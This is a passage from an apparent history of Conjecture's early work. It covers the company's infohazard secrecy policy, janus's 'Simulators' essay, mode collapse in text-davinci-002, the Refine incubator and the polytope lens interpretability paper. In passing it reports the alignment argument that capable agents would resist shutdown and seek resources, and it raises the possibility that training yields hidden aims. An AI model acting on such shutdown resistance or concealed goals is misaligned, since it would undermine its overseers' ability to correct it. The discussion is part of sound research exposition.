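The researcher should take the finding to the project's leader or to Leahy rather than mention it to colleagues over lunch. The two of them discuss what it covers, where it is already written down, who knows about it and who should. The finding becomes secret by default because it could conceivably advance AI capabilities. Anyone may also request secrecy for a new project, and Leahy has to agree unless he can show that the matter is too complicated to accept immediately. The original project can remain public while a secret one splits off to test the faster training.

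The new access document lists the researcher, the project leader and Leahy. They move their notes and code to a folder only they can open, and from then on they discuss the finding aloud where possible, because written messages leave traces. This reverses EleutherAI's habit of working in searchable text.

The researcher needs an engineer to repeat the test on a larger network. She raises this with the project leader, and everyone on the list can then object. Leahy decides if anyone does. He can also veto the engineer when nobody objects, though he is supposed to do so only if he has private information about why adding the engineer would be a bad idea. If someone at a conference describes a very similar idea to the researcher, she may listen but may not discuss her own work, even if they are unlikely to meet again.

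Now suppose the larger network trains no faster than usual, so the finding looks harmless. All four people must agree to change the project from secret to private. To publish it, they must all agree again, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. When Conjecture released the policy, it had not yet confirmed who these outsiders would be, but it suggested the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, among others. If both groups approve, the researcher can post the result on the Alignment Forum.

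If the larger network does train faster, the project stays secret. The four could agree that the part about understanding neurons is safe to share more widely, but that part would then be private under the rules, so the researcher would still need the outsiders' approval to publish it.

One worried employee can thus easily start a secret project, and any member can later prevent its release. Commenters on LessWrong's copy of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* thought this process would be slow. One, from Lightcone, which runs the site, warned that outside reviewers expected to answer in days would take months, and suggested a deadline of about a month. The same commenter objected to deciding by consensus and preferred to make one person responsible. Another pointed out that a secret becomes harder to declassify as more people learn it, even though it also becomes harder to keep.

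### Enforcement

Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements, and would dismiss anyone who deliberately leaked an infohazard. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, and the others who knew the secret could see his reasoning. If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would decide, possibly with outside help. People who made honest mistakes were to report them quickly and could expect leniency, especially in the first few months.

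EleutherAI had no comparable power over its volunteers. Its second retrospective includes a joke that Leahy founded a company so he could legally force employees to cover the walls with pictures of geese "and to not share infohazards".

The rules also affected people's private lives. Conjecture's staff were mostly young immigrants who socialised largely with one another and often talked about work. Conjecture advised them not to tell romantic partners about secret projects, since every colleague would then have to trust every partner. It acknowledged that keeping secrets is emotionally hard, and considered bringing a trusted friend into a secret project but telling them only its outline. But it wrote that by default it should avoid employing people who found secrecy difficult.

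### The policy in use

Conjecture was withholding answers before it had written down its rules for doing so. In adamShimi's thread in April 2022, Charlie Steiner asked whether interpretability tools built for current models would work on more general systems, and how. Leahy said he expected them to, but that the explanation might be infohazardous and he wanted to have it reviewed internally. Another participant, riceissa, later asked whether the review had happened and what the outcome was. Nobody answered in the thread, so outsiders could not tell whether Leahy's explanation was dangerous, whether it was weak, or whether he had just not had time to reply.

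Still, Conjecture published a good deal. Its *Latest Articles* lists 32 entries between 8 April 2022 and 25 February 2023, and LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* includes several others from the same months. More than half of the 32 came after 23 November, when Conjecture decided to publish faster, except on infohazards. That month it also shared a notebook containing the code for its post on transformer weight matrices. The critics of 2023 even complained that its standard for publishing was too low.

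Conjecture kept publishing under the non-disclosure default, but these numbers do not show how much it withheld. Many of the early posts were essays on research methods or on why alignment is difficult, which were unlikely to help anyone train a model. None of the 32 entries is a language model release, the kind of publication EleutherAI was best known for.

Conjecture had hoped other organisations would adopt similar rules. Researchers at two laboratories could then talk more freely, because each would know how the other handled secrets. According to Conjecture's *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), many people and organisations praised the policy, but none had publicly committed to anything similar, though as far as Conjecture knew, one had done so privately.

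Conjecture found other alignment laboratories more willing to cooperate than it had expected, and it benefited from their workshops and comments on its research. That November, its interpretability team published an overview of discussions with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research and elsewhere. The laboratories had many useful conversations without shared disclosure policies, though such policies might have allowed them to discuss more sensitive results.

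### Who could judge the work

The 2023 critics considered the policy fairly standard, similar to how hedge funds and classified projects divide up information. But they worried about the power it gave Leahy, the only person guaranteed to see everything. Employees might not know that large parts of the company's work existed, so they would struggle to assess its strategy or notice if it was making AI more dangerous. The critics admitted that they did not know how much Conjecture was hiding from its staff.

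In 2022, the Lightcone commenter had raised a related problem that Leahy himself would face. The commenter argued that a chief executive who alone knows all the secrets has nobody to think through the company's whole situation with, so at least two people should know everything. This modest change would also have provided some check on Leahy, who already held the only seat on the board.

As far as the critics knew, Leahy or a majority of the owners could also overturn the policy at any time. Employees were bound by nondisclosure agreements, but nothing required the company to keep its own rules. The critics thought a reversal was a real possibility because Leahy had, in their view, moved from extreme openness to extreme secrecy with little explanation. That overstates the change, since Leahy had explained the new default in April 2022 and EleutherAI had always said there were models it would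 not release. Still, if Leahy could rewrite the policy, it was weak evidence of what the company would do under commercial pressure.

Conjecture called the critique a hit piece and declined to answer it point by point. In its reply, it did not mention the infohazard policy. It argued that it had been unusually open in its August 2022 talks with potential funders, and offered to publish them if the other participants agreed. The company also had a standing offer to debate anyone in public. This partly answers the complaint about outsiders, but doesn't help an employee who cannot find out what another team is doing. When the critics tried to assess the company's next research agenda, cognitive emulation, they too found that Conjecture was withholding the details.

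Nora Belrose, who had taken over EleutherAI's neglected work on the tuned lens, argued for openness in the group's second retrospective. She called EleutherAI by far the most transparent organisation working on interpretability and alignment. She thought too many people concerned about alignment believe that open models and open publication are harmful because they bring AGI closer or help the wrong people, an argument she understood but strongly disagreed with. Belrose had joined after a friend described the research in one of EleutherAI's public channels, and said she could not have done much of her later work without the group's computing power and volunteers.

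Conjecture accepted part of this argument, writing in its policy that 99% of ideas are not solutions and are valuable only because they give other people something to think about. The disagreement was about whether the remaining few are dangerous enough to justify checking every idea before sharing it. Belrose's statement does not address the case Leahy feared most, an interpretability result that also makes models cheaper to train. She could, however, point to research that openness had made possible. Conjecture could not describe a harmful discovery it had kept secret without breaking its own rules, so outsiders could see the drawbacks of its secrecy but not whether it had prevented any harm.

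## The April 2022 research agenda and its conceptual projects

Much of what Conjecture published in 2022 followed a short agenda set out in its April announcement. Conjecture planned to do prosaic alignment research, which assumes that developers will build advanced AI with current machine-learning methods. It also wanted this work to be relevant to the harder problem of aligning an AI far more capable than people.

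### Assumptions and directions

Besides expecting AGI soon, Conjecture broadly accepted the scaling hypothesis, the idea that neural networks will keep gaining general abilities as developers make them larger and train them on more data. It also thought the first AGI would probably use modern designs and training methods. If scaling is enough, developers do not need a new invention to build AGI, and the system researchers will have to align will be similar in kind to GPT-3. Otherwise, studying GPT-3 might reveal little about AGI. Leahy thought practice in building alignment methods would be valuable even then, though he did not expect AGI to depart from neural networks.

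The agenda had three initial directions. One was to find new ways of thinking about large language models, in particular as simulators of the characters and processes that appear in text. Conjecture hoped this would raise different questions about alignment and help it predict how such models would develop.

Another direction was mechanistic interpretability that would still work on models with many billions of parameters. Conjecture took its lead from the researchers Chris Olah and David Bau, but wanted to do less of the work on circuits, in which researchers trace how small groups of neurons compute something together. It gave three examples of possible projects:

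- locating a fact inside a transformer and editing it, so that a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris would place it in Rome instead;
- automating interpretation, for instance by training a language model to label neurons with their meanings;
- working out the general procedures behind abilities such as in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

These were only illustrations, and the interpretability team's first paper, on dividing a network into linear regions, took up a different problem.

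The last direction was the history and philosophy of alignment. Conjecture wanted to map the field's approaches, translate between them and revive ideas that researchers had dropped too early. It also planned an incubator for newcomers with their own research ideas.

Like Redwood Research, Conjecture planned to work mainly on prosaic alignment and accepted the field's unusual ways of reasoning. Leahy told Perez in adamShimi's thread that Conjecture's agenda was riskier than Redwood's because it added conceptual research and research on how to do research. Conjecture shared Anthropic's belief in scaling and interest in interpretability, but planned to give more weight to conceptual research. This research most distinguished Conjecture from the other two organisations, and was the part of its agenda that drew least on EleutherAI's experience of training models.

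### The model as simulator

On 2 September 2022, janus, a pseudonymous Conjecture researcher, published *Simulators*, an essay mainly about what kind of thing a language model is. Alignment theorists had mostly worried about agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve a goal. They argued that a capable agent with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both help with most goals. In the 2010s, reinforcement learning seemed to be the most likely route to AGI. It trains a program with rewards for what its actions achieve, which tends to produce agents.

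OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token in text by a huge number of people, yet it could write convincingly as someone with plans and desires. janus argued that it did not fit the older categories. In janus's view, it was not an agent, because it pursued no consistent goal, nor an oracle, a system built to give true answers, because its training rewarded realistic text, and what people write is often wrong.

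janus proposed to call such a model a simulator. To generate text, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. janus compares the network to the laws of physics, and the growing text to a world that changes under those laws. The things that appear in the text are simulacra (singular: simulacrum). They may be people, but a storm or a committee would also count. Physics governs a student who is sitting an exam, but physics does not want to pass. Likewise, janus argued, goals belong to the characters and not to the network that produces them.

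Suppose a model is given the prompt "The captain meant to sail at dawn. The harbour master, who had taken a bribe to keep her in port, said". It gives "that" a probability of 40% and "nothing" 5%, and thousands of other tokens share the rest. The program happens to draw "that" and runs the model again on the longer text. Some fifty tokens later, the harbour master has found a fault in the ship's papers and the captain is offering a larger bribe. If the first draw had been "nothing", the harbour master might have untied the ship's boat and let it drift away.

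Both characters plan, and each is trying to defeat the other. The same weights produced both, so there is no good answer to which one the network supports. If the next line begins a chapter set ten years later, both may disappear, and the model will predict that chapter just as it predicted the quarrel.

janus explained this by the way developers train such models. During training, the network only predicts text that already exists. Its own stories play no part, so nothing rewards it for steering a story towards an ending that is easy to predict. An agent that valued accurate prediction would have a reason to do exactly that, and to resist being switched off as well. janus summed up the argument in the "prediction orthogonality thesis": a model trained to predict can simulate characters with any goals and any degree of skill, up to a limit set by the model's own power.

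A model's test results can depend on the skill of the character it is simulating. If the captain has to work out from a table when the tide will turn, and the story has presented her as a fool, a wrong answer may be the better prediction, even if the same network would give the right one for an experienced navigator. Her mistake would no more show the network's limits than a student's failed exam shows the limits of the laws of physics. janus therefore thought that researchers were underestimating GPT-3, because a failed test might only show that they had used a poor prompt. One Reddit user reported getting a correct answer immediately after telling the model to simulate a "supersmart version of itself". This is a single anecdote, but researchers had repeatedly found that GPT-3 did better when they changed the prompt.

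janus also drew a lesson for using models in alignment research. Asking a model to write out a solution as it might appear in an article from the distant future is probably a poor method, because a finished article doesn't follow the steps by which someone would find the answer. It would be better to have the model simulate people working towards one.

Even so, a simulator isn't necessarily safe. A character that plans a crime is dangerous if someone lets its output control a bank account, whether or not the network itself has goals. The theory also assumes that training produces a predictor, rather than a system with hidden aims that happens to predict well. janus acknowledged this assumption and left it for later posts.

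### Mode collapse and a mistaken cause

OpenAI was already changing its models in ways that the theory did not cover. On 8 November janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which compared the original GPT-3 (davinci) with text-davinci-002, a version OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Mode collapse is a drastic narrowing of a model's output towards a few answers.

davinci gave varied replies to the question "Are bugs real?" The newer model almost always replied that there was no one answer, and often assigned more than 99% probability to each successive token. janus then altered the reply partway through and let the model continue. In one test, janus inserted a remark that people who believe in bugs naively mistake shadows for substance. The model continued in line with the remark, then ended with the same sentence as before, word for word, saying that it was up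 to the individual to decide.

The two models also differed when janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 gave 97 a much higher probability than other numbers. Stating in the prompt that the number came from a fair die did not remove this bias. text-davinci-002 spread its probability much more evenly when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, a program that runs computer code, so it had not entirely lost the ability to do so.

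Raising the temperature, a setting that gives unlikely tokens a better chance, did not restore the variety in the newer model's output, which suggested that the model had not just become more confident across the board. Little changed at a temperature of 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. OpenAI might have taught the model a stock reply to controversial questions, but that would not easily explain why it also kept giving the same anticlimactic ending to a story about a lawyer hired by a Google chatbot, which was unlikely to resemble its training examples. janus observed that in such cases the model behaved more like an agent with a goal than like a simulator.

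The post's original title wrongly attributed mode collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and developers then train the model to produce answers that would score well. Several well-placed sources told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on examples that people had rated highly. Within about two weeks, janus had added a correction at the top of the post, changed its title and announced the error in a separate post, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*.

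janus had discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had pointed out the mistake. The observations still stand, but they are evidence about a different training method. janus continued to think that RLHF could cause mode collapse too, citing an OpenAI summarising model that had been pushed so far towards high scores that it reused one template, complete with spelling mistakes. A later comparison, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found the effect to be stronger in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, some of which gave more varied output than the original models.

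This mistake would have been hard to make with a model whose training was public, such as GPT-NeoX-20B. Leahy had wanted Conjecture to have its own models for controlled experiments, but here a Conjecture researcher was studying a competitor's model without knowing how the competitor had made it. Researchers continued to study the phenomenon after the first explanation was dropped. Gwern Branwen's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* lists work on it from 2025, including a method for reducing it called verbalized sampling.

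### Objections, and later work on personas

"Simulators" was popular, and many readers said it had clarified their thinking. In its November retrospective, however, Conjecture reported that experienced alignment researchers, who already had their own intuitions about language models, did not find the idea helpful. Conjecture also regretted spending months on a single main result. janus later agreed that most of the essay was obvious and uncontroversial, but thought it had been useful to supply words for things that people struggled to express. That seems fair, since many readers in 2022 still talked about GPT-3 as though it were one person with one set of opinions.

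A more serious problem is that the essay contains no experiment and its central idea is hard to test. Whatever a model writes, one can describe a character who would have written it, but the description doesn't explain how the network produced the text, which is what interpretability researchers want to know. janus did note that an agent that cared about prediction, unlike a simulator, would try to make its text easier to predict, a difference that could in principle be observed. But if a model did this, one could still say that its training had not produced a true simulator.

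Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, objected that prediction can be harder than anything the characters do. For example, a web page might list the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The person who wrote it only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right reaches the product first and has to factorise it to predict what follows. A network that learned to do this well would have an ability that none of its characters needed, so understanding the characters would not fully explain the network. The objection does not refute the theory, because janus had already written that a predictor could surpass everyone it learned from, but it shows how little the theory explains about what happens inside the network.

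One of the essay's supporting examples was also wrong. janus claimed that a system called Decision Transformer had matched the best results in its field after learning only from random behaviour. A reader who had run such tests replied that the system trained on random data reached 4% of the performance it achieved with expert data.

Companies now train most chatbots to answer as one helpful assistant, which in janus's terms is another simulacrum. In 2025 Anthropic researchers found a way to measure character traits such as malice and flattery in a language model's activations. They compared the model's average activations when it displayed a trait with those when it did not, and called the difference a persona vector. Adding this vector to the activations made the trait stronger. In 2026 another group at Anthropic proposed that a model first learns many characters from text, and that later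 training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. This is close to janus's account, with the later training added. The group left open whether the network might have aims of its own apart from the assistant's, and the work on persona vectors does not settle that question either.

### Shimi's essays on method

Adam Shimi led the work on the history and philosophy of alignment, which Conjecture called epistemology, the study of knowledge. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, published the day after the company's announcement, Shimi (2022) argued that no existing alignment proposal was likely to work but that researchers should still pursue many of them. Shimi gave the example of Copernicus's model of the solar system, which at first predicted the planets' positions no better than the older model it eventually replaced. Another example was the chemists who worked out the formulas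 of basic molecules by combining several methods, each only partly right. Shimi concluded that alignment needed people who would notice different kinds of evidence more than it needed cleverer people.

In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (June 2022), Shimi explained why ordinary scientific habits might fail. Engineers usually know roughly how much force their designs must withstand, can examine what they are studying, and can try again when it breaks. Apollo engineers constantly broke parts and improved them until they held. Nobody can yet examine a superintelligent AI, and there might be no chance to try again after a first failure. Shimi questioned three further assumptions: that the future will resemble an average of what happens now, that researchers can study a system in isolation, and that it will respond to interference in a simple way. Cancer cells, for example, can adapt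 when a drug blocks one of the pathways they depend on.

The two essays are compatible, because a mistaken theory does far less harm than a mistaken AGI. But the second essay is in tension with the rest of the agenda. If current systems are a poor guide to the dangerous ones, experiments on GPT-3 are of limited use. Conjecture hoped otherwise mainly because it assumed that AGI would come from the same methods. Shimi did not claim to have solved this, and Conjecture judged in November that the epistemology work had mostly pointed at the hard problem without making progress on it.

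### The Refine incubator

Shimi also put the case for variety into practice with Refine, a three-month incubator for researchers who would develop radically different approaches to alignment. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) announced its first participants. Other programmes usually placed newcomers with an established researcher, and Shimi thought the newcomers absorbed that person's view of the problem before they could form their own. Refine would instead have a generalist mentor, who was Shimi for the first group. Participants did not have to work on Conjecture's agenda or stay with the company afterwards.

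The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker associated with effective altruism, paid for the programme, which ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London. The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about it a good deal on their own, and one was fairly new to it. They spent the first two weeks on the philosophy of science and on models of the alignment problem. For the next ten weeks, they proposed ideas, discussed them with Shimi, and then developed them or wrote up why they were dropping them.

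In *What I Learned Running Refine* (24 November 2022), Shimi gave the programme zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. By less strict standards, Refine had done well. The participants wrote about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the programme. The posts that Bloom (2022) lists in *Refine* include Bricman's on testing alignment proposals against risk scenarios and Shen's on treating AI safety as an engineering problem.

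Shimi blamed the programme's design more than its participants. Conjecture had advertised on websites and chat servers popular with effective altruists and rationalists, a community centred on LessWrong, so it was unlikely to attract linguists or sociologists. It also hadn't selected strictly enough for people who were ready to work alone. Although Refine was meant to keep newcomers from adopting a mentor's view of the problem, the group spent much of its time discussing the theories of Shimi, its only mentor, and getting feedback on ideas. Shimi thought that exercises, a survey of existing research and early attempts to find flaws in theories of alignment would have been more useful.

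Three months is also a very short time to produce a new research agenda, and five people are too few to show whether the method could work. But Shimi had come to doubt the aim of training people to find new directions, because it left the hardest question, what solving alignment requires, to somebody else. Shimi preferred to work on that question directly, and other programmes were by then training newcomers, so Conjecture planned no second group.

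Refine kept some of EleutherAI's openness to people without credentials, and its participants published their work openly, but newcomers had to be selected to take part.

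## The polytope lens, which divides a network into linear regions

While Refine ran, Conjecture's interpretability team worked on one long project about how networks represent things. On 23 September 2022 it posted *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* on the Alignment Forum, and a preprint followed in November. Sid Black and Lee Sharkey were the joint lead authors. The team proposed dividing the space of activations into regions, called polytopes, to account for the neurons' thresholds. It thought that many researchers neglected these thresholds when they assumed that a network represents each feature by a direction.

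### What directions leave out

Researchers had turned to directions because many single neurons are polysemantic. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the team found a neuron that responded to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps to boats. A neuron in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI language model, responded to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and some prepositions. A direction often has one meaning even when individual neurons have several. But in superposition the directions overlap, so some must also respond to more than one feature.

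Thresholds let a network handle this. Suppose one neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both are active, they can push a car neuron in a later layer over its threshold, while the later neurons for cats, clocks and dogs receive too little input to switch on. An activation's meaning therefore depends partly on which later neurons it switches on, and a list of directions leaves that out.

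The strength of an activation causes a further difficulty. In a purely linear network, doubling all the activations in a layer would double every final score, so the highest-scoring class would stay the same. In a real network, doubling them can switch later neurons on or off. When the team scaled up the activations that a photograph of a cougar produced in a hidden layer, their direction stayed the same, but the network classified the image as a cheetah. The team took some comfort from this mistake because a cheetah is at least another big cat. On the simplest version of the direction view, however, scaling should only strengthen what the activations represent. The team wanted to know over what range of activations a direction keeps its meaning.

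### How ReLUs divide a space

A very small network is enough to show the idea. It has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

A = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)  B = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  output = 2A + B

On a graph with axes x₁ and x₂, the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 separates the points where A is on from those where it is off. The line x₁ = x₂ does the same for B. The two lines divide the plane into four polytopes, or regions with flat sides, though these four are open on some sides. Within a polytope, each neuron either stays off or passes on its sum unchanged, so a single formula without thresholds gives the output.

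| Code | Where it applies | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | 3x₁ + x₂ − 2 |
| 10 | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 |
| 01 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
| 00 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 |

The code has one digit for each neuron, 1 for on and 0 for off. The team called it a spline code, after the spline, a mathematical function made of simple pieces.

At the point (1, 0.5), both neurons output 0.5, so the code is 11 and the network's output is 1.5. Halving the point to (0.5, 0.25) lowers A's sum to −0.25, which switches A off, while B outputs 0.25. The code is now 01 and the network's output is 0.25. In a purely linear network, halving the input would halve the output to 0.75. The point's direction from the origin is unchanged, but it has crossed A's line.

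The same small step also has different effects in different regions. Adding 0.1 to x₁ raises the output by 0.3 in region 11, by 0.2 in 10 and by 0.1 in 01, and does nothing in 00. Within any one region, the effect is the same everywhere. The team therefore saw polytopes as a correction to the direction view, which still holds inside each region.

Neurons in later layers add boundaries that bend. Suppose another neuron switches on when 2A + B exceeds 1. In region 01, its boundary is the line x₁ − x₂ = 1. This boundary meets A's line at (1, 0) and continues on the other side along 3x₁ + x₂ = 3. A spline code can cover any run of consecutive layers. It then identifies both a region of the first layer's input space and the path that activations take through the run, because it lists which neurons are on.

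A set of n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ codes. Real networks use far fewer, but still too many for anyone to study one by one. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counts them in a two-layer transformer with 256 ReLU neurons in each layer. Across 220,738 samples, the first layer produced 67,313 different codes and the second produced 145,834, so each code in the second layer occurred only about 1.5 times on average.

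For this reason the team looked at groups of polytopes. Two polytopes that share a boundary have codes that differ in one digit. The number of digits that differ between any two codes is their Hamming distance. Regions 11 and 01, for example, differ only in whether A contributes, so their formulas differ by 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is zero at the boundary and grows gradually beyond it. Inputs whose codes have a smaller Hamming distance share more of the computation. A network could treat two inputs of similar meaning alike by placing them in nearby polytopes, so the team proposed that a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes.

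This is only true on average, because a single neuron can have a large effect on the output. If the output were 200A + B, moving from (0.5, 0.25) to (1, 0.5) would still change only one digit, but the output would rise from 0.25 to 100.5. The team had to assume that no neuron has unusually large weights.

### Clusters with one meaning

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* makes three predictions. One is that a polysemantic direction passes through several regions, each with a single meaning. The team looked for such regions using HDBSCAN, a program that finds groups of points lying close together.

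The team ran OpenAI's GPT-2 small on text from the Pile's test set. It took six tokens from each 1,024-token passage and recorded the activations of all 3,072 neurons in an MLP layer for each token. For the image data, it used InceptionV1's activations at one fixed position in each picture. Most clusters seemed to have one meaning. Some image clusters contained particular kinds of animal, and some clusters from GPT-2's later layers contained DNA sequences or words for particular emotions.

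The team then discarded the strengths of the activations and clustered only the spline codes, using Hamming distance. These clusters also made sense. An early layer grouped "http" with "https", and a later one grouped different terms for the patients in medical trials. Other clusters contained decimal points, references to figures and tables, or spans of time. The codes alone captured a mildly surprising amount of meaning because each digit puts an upper or lower limit on one neuron's sum, and thousands of such limits confine the activations to a small region.

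The strength of this evidence is hard to judge. The team assessed the clusters by reading examples and did not report what share had a single meaning. It was also unsure of some labels, and described one cluster as words followed by commas, or perhaps "conjunctive pronouns". A reader who tried HDBSCAN on GPT-2 small reported that the maintainer of the usual Python version advised against applying it directly to data with 768 dimensions, a quarter of the number in the team's data.

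More importantly, almost any theory would predict clusters like these, because a network that treats similar inputs alike will give them similar activations. Another reader pointed out that it would be much more striking to measure how far each example lies along one polysemantic direction and find that different stretches of it have different meanings. That would tie the direction's meanings to the regions it crosses.

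The team came closest to such a test with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each set of activations as a sum of shared patterns in varying, non-negative amounts. Each pattern is a direction. The team extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT-2 small, measured how closely each token's activations pointed along each one, and checked which spline-code cluster the token belonged to. The tokens that best matched a direction mostly belonged to the same cluster, and the same was true in InceptionV1. If polytopes were all that mattered, even these directions might have crossed many boundaries and changed their meaning.

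The team concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer, as its rivals would have expected. The rivals thought that neurons look polysemantic because they are the wrong axes, and that a better method finds the right ones. The team considered its prediction confirmed, but it had mainly shown that regions with one meaning exist, not that a polysemantic direction runs through several of them.

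### Boundaries between classes

The team also predicted that a trained network would place more boundaries between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class. One reason is that boundaries can stop overlapping features from activating each other's neurons. Another is that a ReLU can fold the data along its boundary by mapping everything on one side to zero, and a few folds can separate classes that no single flat boundary could.

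To test this, the team compared the spline codes of pairs of images in InceptionV1. Activations for images of different classes are further apart, so more boundaries would separate them even if the boundaries were evenly spread. The team therefore divided the Hamming distance between two codes by the straight-line distance between the activations, which gives the density of boundaries between them.

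The density was higher between classes than within them. The difference was small, and the team's chart starts at 80% of the average density to make it visible, but it was very unlikely to be due to chance (t = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). The t value is the difference divided by the uncertainty in measuring it, so a small difference can have a large t if there are enough pairs. In an untrained network, density was no lower within classes than between them. In the trained network, the difference grew towards the output. That makes sense, because early layers respond to lines and curves, which can differ completely between two photographs of dogs, while later layers respond to fur and faces.

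A related experiment gave weaker results. The team gradually turned the activations for one image into those for another and estimated the density at each step from 150 random points nearby. In an example from an early layer, density was highest in the middle, where the path passed through several other classes, but the team called the trend relatively weak. When the team averaged 200 paths, density in earlier layers rose in the middle. The team attributed this to the path leaving the range of normal activations, which may be unrelated to classes.

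The comparison of classes is still the best evidence in the paper. The untrained network lacked the effect, so training must have influenced where the boundaries lie.

### Scaling the activations

The remaining prediction was about the network's answer changing from cougar to cheetah when its activations were scaled. If polytope boundaries mark the range over which a direction keeps its meaning, the answer should change where the scaled activation crosses many boundaries.

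This was only partly true. As the team scaled an activation down, the density of boundaries peaked about halfway to the origin. The peak appeared in every direction tested, as though a shell of boundaries surrounded the origin. As the team scaled an activation up, the density fell, yet the network still changed its answer many times. The team concluded that boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range.

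The network with two neurons behaves in a similar way. When the point (1, 0.5) is scaled down, it crosses A's line at two-thirds of its original length. It never crosses B's line, which runs through the origin, and when scaled up it crosses neither line. But doubling it raises the output from 1.5 to 5. If a classifier answered "cheetah" for outputs above 2 and "cougar" otherwise, its answer would change although no neuron had switched on or off. Region 11's formula contains the constant −2, which matters less as the inputs grow. The answer can therefore change without the point crossing a boundary, so the prediction was too simple from the start.

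Even the inner limit may not be a limit on meaning, because the shell also appeared when the team replaced an image's activations with random noise. The team suspected that the shell was related to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. But geometry cannot be the whole explanation, because the shell was missing from an untrained network with just as many dimensions. This control was imperfect because the untrained network gave the same answer for every input. The team had not investigated why, but the cause may have been a quirk in their version of InceptionV1.

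### Random networks and normalisation

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom the team had thanked for comments, raised a problem in a reply to the forum post. Before each attention or MLP step, GPT-2 applies LayerNorm, which rescales the vector in the residual stream to a standard length. This does no harm if features are directions, because the vector still points the same way, but if features are polytopes, rescaling could move the vector into the wrong one. This would be hard to control, since the amount of rescaling depends on everything in the stream at that moment. Nanda suggested that training should therefore favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes.

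Sharkey thought this reasonable and said the team had not considered LayerNorm much. But a network could have both. If all the boundaries passed through the origin, every polytope would be an infinite cone, and scaling a vector would never move it out of its cone. Polytopes mattered only for what a perfectly linear model could not explain, but every layer still had thresholds, and explanations would probably need to account for them somewhere.

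Nanda replied that the direction view had never assumed networks were linear. Researchers look for meaningful directions after a layer's thresholds have acted, and treat the thresholds as part of the mechanism that turns one set of directions into another. Every ReLU network, even one with random weights, divides its inputs into polytopes, so the team had to show that polytopes make it easier to work out what a network is doing.

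The team's comparison of classes partly addresses this, since its result depended on training, but it does not show that anyone can use the boundaries to understand a network. The team's better argument concerned combinations of features. Even with a complete list of a layer's feature directions, researchers could not tell which later neurons would switch on without doing the calculation, because each combination of active features would interfere in its own way. The team admitted that directions might be enough if interference were always negligible. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much interference real networks contain, which none of these experiments measured.

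A later forum post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, makes Nanda's point precise. LayerNorm sends all vectors with the same direction to the same point, so an MLP layer applies the same formula to all of them. This removes the scaling problem for a single direction and a single layer. If the two-neuron network first divides each input by its length, a simplified form of LayerNorm, the points (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25) both become roughly (0.89, 0.45), with code 11 and output 1.13.

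The post's title overstates this result. "Monosemantic" here means only that one formula applies, which doesn't guarantee one meaning that a person would recognise. As a commenter noted, the result also covers just one direction at a time. If the stream contains other features, they can move the combined vector into a different region. The result also doesn't extend to several layers. Length matters again once a layer has added its output to the stream, because that output is the same size for a long vector as for a short one and so changes the short one's direction more.

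Another reader asked how polytopes would help with a photograph of a duck on a sunny day. Directions might describe it as the sum of "duck" and "sunny day". A cluster of polytopes might contain only ducks on sunny days, which would give it a single meaning in a sense, but it would not separate the duck from the weather. Twenty features that can each be present or absent form more than a million combinations. Twenty directions could describe them all, whereas clustering might need a separate cluster for each combination.

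Sharkey agreed that this was one of the main questions to answer before polytopes could be really useful. One idea was to look for directions among the spline codes, though Sharkey expected these directions to interfere with one another because they would share neurons. The paper also suggests tracing how a network moves regions around. For example, a network has to bring two very different pictures of cats close together and separate two similar pictures that have different meanings. The team called this representational flow but did not analyse a network this way.

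### Smooth neurons and attention

Strictly speaking, GPT-2 has no polytopes. Its neurons use GELU, a smooth curve that resembles a ReLU but has no sharp corner, so they don't switch on or off at an exact point. The team still assigned each neuron a digit, 1 or 0, based on which side of the threshold it was on. In 2018, Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk had worked out a more exact treatment, in which the digit can take any value between 0 and 1. If a neuron is 60% on, for example, the local formula is a weighted average of the formulas for the regions on either side.

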